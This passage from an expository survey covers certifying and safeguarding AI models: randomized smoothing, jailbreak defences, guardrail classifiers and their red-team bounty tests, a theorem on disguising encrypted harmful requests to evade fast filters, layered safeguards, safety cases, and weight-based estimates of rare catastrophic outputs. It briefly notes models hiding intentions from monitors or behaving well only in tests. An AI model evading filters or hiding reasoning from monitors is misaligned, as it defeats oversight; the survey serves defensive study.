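Suppose that f returns the label "cat" on a share of at least p of the noisy copies, with p above ½. Among all classifiers with this share, the easiest to fool is one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's move. For that classifier, a move of length r reduces the share to

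Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above ½ as long as r is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

So g gives the same label to every image within Euclidean distance R of x (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed if only p is known about f. If the runner-up label's share is known to be at most q, the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

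Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it. Let σ be 0.5, and suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". With 99.9 per cent confidence, p is then at least 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the radius is

R = 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.1

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 allows one value to change completely or a thousand values to change by about 3 per cent each. The guarantee covers every such change, including those unlike any sample, but there is up to a 0.1 per cent chance that the certificate is false because the samples were unrepresentative.

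The method therefore replaces strict soundness with soundness up to a known error rate. In return it treats f as a black box of any size. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and in 2019 no other method could certify classifiers for it at full resolution. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results with the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
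|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certification took 110 seconds per image. More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. A larger radius also requires many more samples, even when every copy gets the same label. At 99.9 per cent confidence, 100,000 unanimous samples certify a radius of 3.8σ, while 5σ would take about 24 million. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not f, so the developer has to deploy g, which is slower. The certificate also covers only inputs near one image, like most of the proofs in VNN-COMP.

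High dimension weakens the guarantee when the attacker can change every pixel value a little. If each of d values can change by up to ε, the Euclidean distance can reach ε√d, so a Euclidean radius R protects against changes of only R/√d per value, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1 allows each value to change by only 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that the guarantee shrinks at least this fast for a large class of noise distributions, so switching to another distribution in that class does not solve the problem.

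For Euclidean distance, the effect of dimension is less clear. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper limit on the radius that includes the factor 5/√d, and infers that the radius shrinks as d grows. But the limit also includes the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise. The √d terms cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ in any dimension. Cohen and colleagues add that higher-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise, so σ can grow with resolution.

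Smoothing is still a standard method for large networks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art in robustness certification because it scales well, and extends it to certify models that process both images and text against changes to the image. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even an error rate below 0.1 per cent is too high for security-critical uses, and that each certificate takes thousands of runs or more. Its alternative avoids sampling error by limiting how fast the network's scores can change, as in Murray's test, and the paper reports scaling this method to a billion parameters. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness of any kind does not yet amount to security.

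Text is a harder case because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains, adding Gaussian noise to a token has no meaning. SmoothLLM, a defence for chatbots, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the replies. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because real attacks succeed gradually less often as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and estimates ε from two known families of attack. This certificate holds only for attacks at least as fragile as those two, and an attacker can look for a less fragile one.

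## Guardrails that screen every input without a guarantee

The certificates available for text cover only attacks that resemble known ones, so chatbot developers also check requests and replies while the system is running. They do this with filters called guardrails, which are usually trained classifiers. A guardrail can screen any input to a model of any size, but it gives no guarantee about any particular input.

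### How a guardrail decides

The classifier reads a request x and the model's reply y and computes a score s(x, y), which is higher the more harmful the exchange appears. The developer chooses a threshold τ, and the guardrail releases the reply only if

s(x, y) < τ

An input filter scores only the request, before the model answers, and an output filter scores only the reply. Chatbots display replies as they generate them, so an output filter has to work before the reply is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic filter that estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

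Anthropic trains these classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden kinds of content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model writes requests and replies of each kind, and other programs translate, paraphrase and combine them with known attacks. The developer can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new training data.

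A verifier gives one verdict on the whole system, whereas a guardrail gives a separate verdict on each exchange. Adding a guardrail does make one property of the system true by construction, namely that every reply it releases has a score below τ. But this does not make the replies harmless, because the classifier, like the trained judge of harm discussed earlier, may fail to recognise harm. (A monitor that enforces an explicit rule instead can come with a proof.)

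Even the property that holds by construction depends on the surrounding software. In Anthropic's tests, one participant seemed to have defeated the classifiers completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged a reply.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. Its guardrail flags 99 per cent of the harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It catches 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests and lets 10 pass. It also stops about 50,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones.

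Harmful requests are so rare that they make up only about 2 per cent of the stopped requests, even though the classifier is right more than 99 per cent of the time. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the same classifier would stop 99,000 harmful requests and 49,500 harmless ones, so two thirds of the stopped requests would be harmful.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. We can estimate by how much if we assume that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to match the rates above.

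| Threshold | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests stopped | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 | 350,000 | 0.3% |
| Original | 10 | 50,000 | 2% |
| Higher | 54 | 5,000 | 16% |

Catching nine more harmful requests adds 300,000 false alarms. If the scores follow bell curves, the only threshold that lets no harmful request pass is one that blocks every request, which makes the guardrail the trivial verifier that always rejects. Developers can reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms only with a better classifier, which moves the two curves further apart.

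Developers often fix the number of false alarms they will tolerate and then catch as much as they can, so the catch rate depends on the classifier and has no guaranteed minimum. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output filters and chose the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits. One limit allowed the filters to raise the refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, by at most half a percentage point.

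The catch rate also depends on which harmful requests are in the test set. A guardrail that stops 99 per cent of them may stop far fewer requests that an attacker wrote to get past it.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

To measure performance against such attackers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. Testers had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400 hours).

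Testers submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no tester got more than six, even across several reports. But this prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable system, with smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. It blocked 95 per cent of 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from its training, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14 per cent. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. This system was tested only against automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human testing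 were done on the prototype, which had a far higher refusal rate.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report human tests and practical drawbacks of the same systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the input filter with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It can recognise harmful replies that look harmless on their own, but it takes more compute to run.

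To reduce computation, they arranged classifiers in a cascade. The first classifier uses little compute and screens every exchange, passing only suspicious ones to a second that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, whose first stage discarded most of the image with little computation.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe sent 5.5 per cent of real traffic to a second classifier, and the final score for those exchanges combined the scores of both.

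The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
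| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design uses much less computation than the first. If the first still adds about as much to the computation needed to run the model as the 2025 system did, the last adds less than 1 per cent.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but would still have about a 12 per cent chance of revealing at most one. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

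Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop must come from something other than the new design, perhaps different thresholds.

Determined testers have bypassed such systems, including an intermediate version of Anthropic's. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute found ways past the safeguards of every model it tested.

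Monitoring can take much more computation when the second stage investigates what an agent has done. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token, followed by automated investigators that examine its actions and available reasoning. This adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation that OpenAI monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, so the system can limit the damage from a harmful action but may not prevent the action.

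### A theorem about fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no fast input filter can work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set number of steps to solve, even for someone with many computers. A standard puzzle gives a number r and asks for the result of squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

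r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. For example, let n be 77, r be 2 and t be 10. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ gives the same answer, 16. With a large n, nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works without the primes.

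Ball and colleagues start with a model M and a source of varied, harmless prompts. Writing such a prompt involves many random choices between words. An attacker can use a puzzle and an encrypted harmful request to make those choices. Both look random, so the prompt looks like any other from that source. A specially built model M′ recovers the choices from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it as M would. On genuinely harmless prompts, M′ almost always behaves exactly like M.

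If a filter F runs much faster than M′, it cannot solve the puzzle in time, and the theorem gives

Pr[F flags a disguised request] ≈ Pr[F flags a harmless prompt]

A filter that blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless prompts therefore blocks about 0.5 per cent of disguised requests. Lowering the threshold does not help, because blocking 99 per cent of disguised requests would also block about 99 per cent of harmless prompts.

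The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter lacks full access to the model's weights while the model is in use. It also assumes that someone has built the model, M′, to solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ may seem contrived, but they point out that weaknesses of this kind have mattered before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed only theoretical. Still, the theorem does not show that ordinary language models respond to disguised requests in this way, and it does not limit the share of ordinary harmful requests that a filter can catch.

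Two further theorems cover slower filters. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the attacker knows the model's public key, no polynomial-time input filter can detect the disguised requests. These results rely on standard assumptions about encryption and don't need puzzles, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that can rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it.

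In the main construction, M′ answers the harmful request openly, so an output filter that recognises harmful replies could still block the reply. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. They define harm in this theorem using a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter can solve. The result applies when harm is hard to see, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

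The main theorem does not apply to a filter that can run as long as the model, because such a filter can solve the puzzle and recover the request. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would itself have to be aligned, and that a developer who had one could use it in place of the model. But solving the puzzle takes only time, so a filter could run as long as the model without being able to do the model's work. Such a filter would still require a lot of computation, and it would not help if the attacker and the model shared a key.

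Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues use reads the model's internal values, so it is not entirely outside the model. M′ decrypts a disguised request before answering it, and a probe might detect this. The theorem does not rule out such detection, but nothing guarantees it.

### Layers that share a weakness

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. For two filters A and B,

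Pr[both miss] = Pr[A misses] × Pr[B misses, given that A misses]

If each filter misses 1 per cent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.01 per cent. Of the 1,000 harmful requests in the earlier example, an average of 0.1 would pass both filters, compared with 10 for one filter alone. But suppose both filters were trained on the same data and both miss a kind of request that makes up 0.9 per cent of the harmful ones. Together they then miss at least 0.9 per cent, 90 times as much as under independence, although each still misses only 1 per cent on its own.

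A second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter independently stops 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, the pair stops almost 1 per cent, or about 100,000 in the example. The developer could instead stop a request only when both filters flag it, which makes false alarms rare but lets through everything that either filter misses. A cascade has part of this weakness, because its second stage checks only the requests that the first stage flags. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging requests.

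Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of layers on a sample of prompts from their human tests. Attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time against a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output filter reduced it further to 0.5 per cent, so the output filter stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input filter. Judging whether the two filters make independent errors would require a figure for the output filter alone. If it stops 95 per cent of attacks on its own, for instance, its failures overlap considerably with the input filter's.

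Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attempted attacks were less closely correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. These results are a good reason to use filters of different kinds, but they cover a fixed collection of attacks, whereas an attacker can keep searching for one that gets past both filters. As with the separately written flight-control programs discussed earlier, testing whether filters fail independently at very low failure rates is as hard as testing the failure rate itself.

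Layers that are not filters can also fail together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and says that OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Monitoring works better if the model states its intentions in its reasoning. A model that hides them is probably misaligned, so alignment and monitoring are likely to fail at the same time.

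### Safety cases

Developers have begun to write safety cases to decide whether partial protections are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, a practice that comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold.

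*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause the harm, that existing safeguards prevent it, or that the model would not cause the harm even if it could. Developers have mostly relied on inability, but this argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. For such a model, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's own behaviour.

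Suppose a developer wants to argue that a chatbot will give at most five harmful replies per 10 million requests. If 1,000 of those requests are harmful, the guardrail misses 1 per cent of them and the model itself refuses 60 per cent of the ones it receives, the chatbot will give four harmful replies. The calculation is correct, but every number used in it depends on a judgement.

| Step | Evidence | What remains a judgement |
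|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests are harmful | A sample of past traffic | Future users will behave in the same way |
| The guardrail misses 10 | Tests with known attacks | New attacks will not work better |
| The model refuses 6 of the 10 | Tests on requests that the guardrail missed | Those requests are typical of later misses |
| Four harmful replies are acceptable | An estimate of the damage each could do | How much damage is worth accepting |

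Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of the last step for weapons. They treat a dangerous project as a series of steps, each of which requires an answer from the chatbot. Based on their most successful tester, they assume a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps and needs a detailed answer at every one, the chance of getting them all is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

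This assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption, because an attacker who has one can use it at every step. The low figure is therefore only as reliable as the claim that no such jailbreak exists, which rests on testers not having found one. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not an estimate.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* ties a safety case to a particular training or deployment context. The Institute later developed an example safety case for safeguards against misuse with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and others. It advises that developers may have to revise a safety case continually, for instance when someone discovers a new jailbreak or parts of a dangerous project that do not involve AI become easier.

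On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before each frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The proposal does not cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi, a commentator on AI, doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks full adoption would be much better than current practice.

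Under the proposal, several senior managers review each safety case and any one of them can veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers responsible for a run would also be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. Because each reviewer has a veto, the reviewers work like layered filters. However, they all read the same document and may share the assumptions of the people who wrote it, in which case an error that one reviewer misses is likely to escape the others too.

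## Using a network's internal structure to shorten proofs or improve estimates

Most numbers in a safety case, such as the share of attacks a guardrail misses, come from tests. Two research programmes try to derive such numbers from a network's weights instead. One proves lower bounds on accuracy and uses an understanding of how the network works to shorten the proofs. The other, at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimates probabilities by assuming that events are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The proofs are sound, but the estimates can be too high or too low.

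### Proofs that use the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to shorten proofs about 151 small transformers. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Each has one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, and they differ only in the random numbers used in training. On average they answer 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs correctly.

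For each proof strategy, Gross and colleagues wrote a program C that computes a number from the weights θ, and proved that

C(θ) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights θ, for every θ

Running C on a particular network then gives a guaranteed lower limit on its accuracy over the full domain. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations C performs. A program that always returns 0 is valid but useless, and one that tries all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation.

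In these transformers, the attention head gives each number a weight that grows exponentially with its size, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. On average, a number gets about 3.44 times the weight of the number just below it. If the input contains 41, 40 and two much smaller numbers, 41 gets about 77 per cent of the weight. Even if the other three are all 40, it still gets 53 per cent.

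This structure makes most inputs redundant. Fix the largest number and the last number in the input, and call the other two a and b. The network prefers a given wrong answer to the right one only if a certain sum is positive. If the order of the numbers has no effect, this sum has one separate term for each number, so

S(a, b) = ½ S(a, a) + ½ S(b, b)

If the network is right when two positions both hold a and when both hold b, it is also right when one holds a and the other holds b. So the verifier only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and there are about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the proof assumes the worst order.

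The verifier can shorten the proof further by treating all sufficiently small third numbers together, because they get little weight. It assumes the worst case for them, which loosens the bound.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
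| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |

The averaging trick reduces the kind of precision loss that occurs when interval arithmetic is applied to x − x. Suppose the verifier needs the minimum of −y + (y + z), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. Minimising the two parts separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, although the true minimum is 0. If the verifier first averages the second part over z, which gives y + ½, and moves that average into the first part, the first part becomes ½ and the second becomes z − ½. Their minimums are ½ and −½, which add up to 0.

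Simplifying the attention scores did not save any work overall, because the verifier still had to multiply out the matrices that copy numbers to the output. Gross and colleagues could not shorten that step much.

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. Gross and colleagues also checked the approach on 604 further models with other input lengths.

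Even the 95.3 per cent bound allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Random testing gives a tighter bound with much less work, since 1,000 correct answers in a row show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. The proof's bound, however, is certain. A proof of this kind would establish a safety property only if its lower bound reached 100 per cent.

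### Small errors that compound

An interpretation never describes a trained network perfectly. What it leaves out looks like noise, and a sound proof has to allow for the worst case of that noise. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 unexplained errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 1 in magnitude, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100.

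Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. They could replace the complete table of attention scores with a simple approximation with little loss. But when they approximated each of the matrices behind the table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. In deeper networks, the errors can compound over more steps.

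Later work has mostly used compact proofs to judge interpretations. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A wrong explanation can loosen the bound but cannot make it false. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this test to networks that learn to combine the elements of a finite group, which generalises addition on a clock face. The paper turns two conflicting earlier accounts of how these networks work, along with its own, into accuracy proofs, and concludes that the earlier accounts do not fully explain the networks' behaviour.

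*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the internal values of several layers using one shared list of features. Because the layers share features, a proof might not need to translate between separate descriptions of each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a general method instead of arguments made by hand for a single task. It certifies mechanisms through up to four layers of a synthetic transformer and demonstrates pruning, the removal of unneeded parts, on a model with 1,218 parameters.

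Other researchers use network verifiers to find circuits, which are parts of a network that are enough to reproduce a behaviour, and to prove that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models.

### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might deal with compounding errors by replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies a way to make such estimates, called heuristic arguments. An estimator of this kind treats quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a connection, then revises its answer. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way informally.

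For two events A and B, the exact rule is

Pr[A and B] = Pr[A] × Pr[B] + Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much more often the events coincide than they would if they were independent. The presumption of independence sets this term to zero until there is a reason to change it.

Suppose that a network produces a harmful output only when two internal signals are both on, and that each is on for 1 per cent of inputs. The initial estimate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Someone then reads the weights and finds that a certain phrase, present in 0.5 per cent of inputs, always turns on both signals. On the remaining inputs, each signal is on about 0.5 per cent of the time. The new estimate is

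0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025² ≈ 0.00503

which is 50 times higher. A further look might show that, without the phrase, one signal needs some internal value to be positive and the other needs it to be negative. The signals then cannot coincide on those inputs, and the estimate falls slightly to 0.005.

Both revisions improve the estimate, but the procedure doesn't show how many other connections remain undiscovered. Someone could also make a dangerous network look safe, without stating anything false, by reporting only the connections that lower the estimate. The main problem Christiano and colleagues leave open is whether any estimator can accept the valid uses of this reasoning without also accepting spurious ones.

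The Alignment Research Center wants to use such estimates to prevent catastrophic behaviour. According to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, it plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice for the next token. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Spanish text or Python code. They chose 256 target tokens for each source and model. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs,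 so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target token at all.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. With p for the original distribution of inputs and q for one that makes the target more likely, they rely on the identity

Pr[target] = average over q of (p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if x produces the target, otherwise 0)

For example, an input that is 1,000 times more likely under q than under p has a weight of 1/1,000. One version adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can favour particular combinations of tokens.

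The remaining two methods work without finding an input that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial samples. The other method, the simplest, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

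Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on always guessing the same number. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used the loss

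p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Squared error on a logarithmic scale, which penalises both mistakes equally, gave qualitatively the same results. Wu and Hilton also rescaled each method's estimates using known true probabilities, partly because the first loss is undefined for an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that an auditor would not have those probabilities.

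That paper also explains that quadratic logit decomposition can err because uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. Suppose X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. X and X² are uncorrelated, but treating them as independent gives a probability of 2/9 to the impossible case where X is 0 and X² is 1. In the experiments, such errors mostly led to overestimates of the probabilities of rare events.

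The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ might consist of eight steps, each with a probability of 1/10 given the one before. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could perform better because it errs toward overestimates.

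Wu and Hilton still see a case for methods that do not search for failures. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit scrambled summary. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that hash's probability. This estimate comes from knowing how the function works, whereas the tail forecasts discussed earlier extend a trend measured in observed outputs.

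They also suggest a use against models that behave well only in tests. An auditor could define a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. That probability could be far smaller than those in the experiments, which went down to 10⁻⁹. If all ten-token prompts are equally likely, a single bad prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷.

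### Whether such estimates can beat sampling

After this work, the team turned to theory and to simpler networks with random weights, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposed a standard for judging such methods, the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that every network has a reasonably short explanation from which an estimator can do at least as well as random sampling. If sampling uses N runs, the estimator should take about as long as N runs and satisfy

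(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the output / N

on average over a range of questions about the network. Without the range of questions, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce the answer from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs it has tried are representative. Suppose that a rough argument gives an average output of 0 on n-bit inputs, and that 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural grounds for changing the estimate for the other inputs.

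The centre expects such estimators to beat sampling by a wide margin on highly structured networks. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its overall probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe, while roughly estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million runs. On unstructured functions, the centre hopes only to match sampling.

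An estimator that only matches the accuracy of random sampling is of little use for rare events. If an event has a probability of 10⁻¹² and N is a million, the formula allows an error of about 10⁻⁹, so an estimator that always answers zero meets the standard. A LessWrong post, *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, makes the same point using a lock that opens on only one combination. The practical value of the principle therefore depends on how much estimators outperform sampling on trained networks.

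*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest result so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers. The method uses a network's weights to estimate its average output on normally distributed inputs, without running it on any of them. It computes the means, the covariances and, if needed, higher-order statistics called cumulants for each layer in turn. For example, if a ReLU's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

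The method needs less computation than sampling because it replaces many runs of the network with one calculation using covariances. In a network with n neurons per layer, updating all the covariances takes about n³ operations per layer and gives a mean squared error of about 1/n². Sampling needs about n² runs to reach the same error, and each run takes about n² operations per layer, so the total is about n⁴ per layer. Wu and colleagues prove a factor-of-n advantage of this kind for networks of fixed depth whose nonlinear steps are polynomials. They tested the method on ReLU networks.

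At a width of 256 and with the same number of arithmetic operations as sampling, the best versions reduced the squared error by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order statistics. These comparisons don't measure running time. Auxiliary calculations take up most of the running time in the current software, but Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

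Wu and colleagues also estimated the probabilities of rare events in four-layer networks, with a compute budget that allowed 5,695 sampling runs. Their method's relative error was below 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times lower than one in 5,695, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower. So for wide, shallow, random networks, estimates from the weights can beat sampling with the same amount of compute. Wu and colleagues do not know whether this is possible for very deep or narrow networks, and they describe trained networks as a key challenge.

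### Partial explanations and wrong estimates

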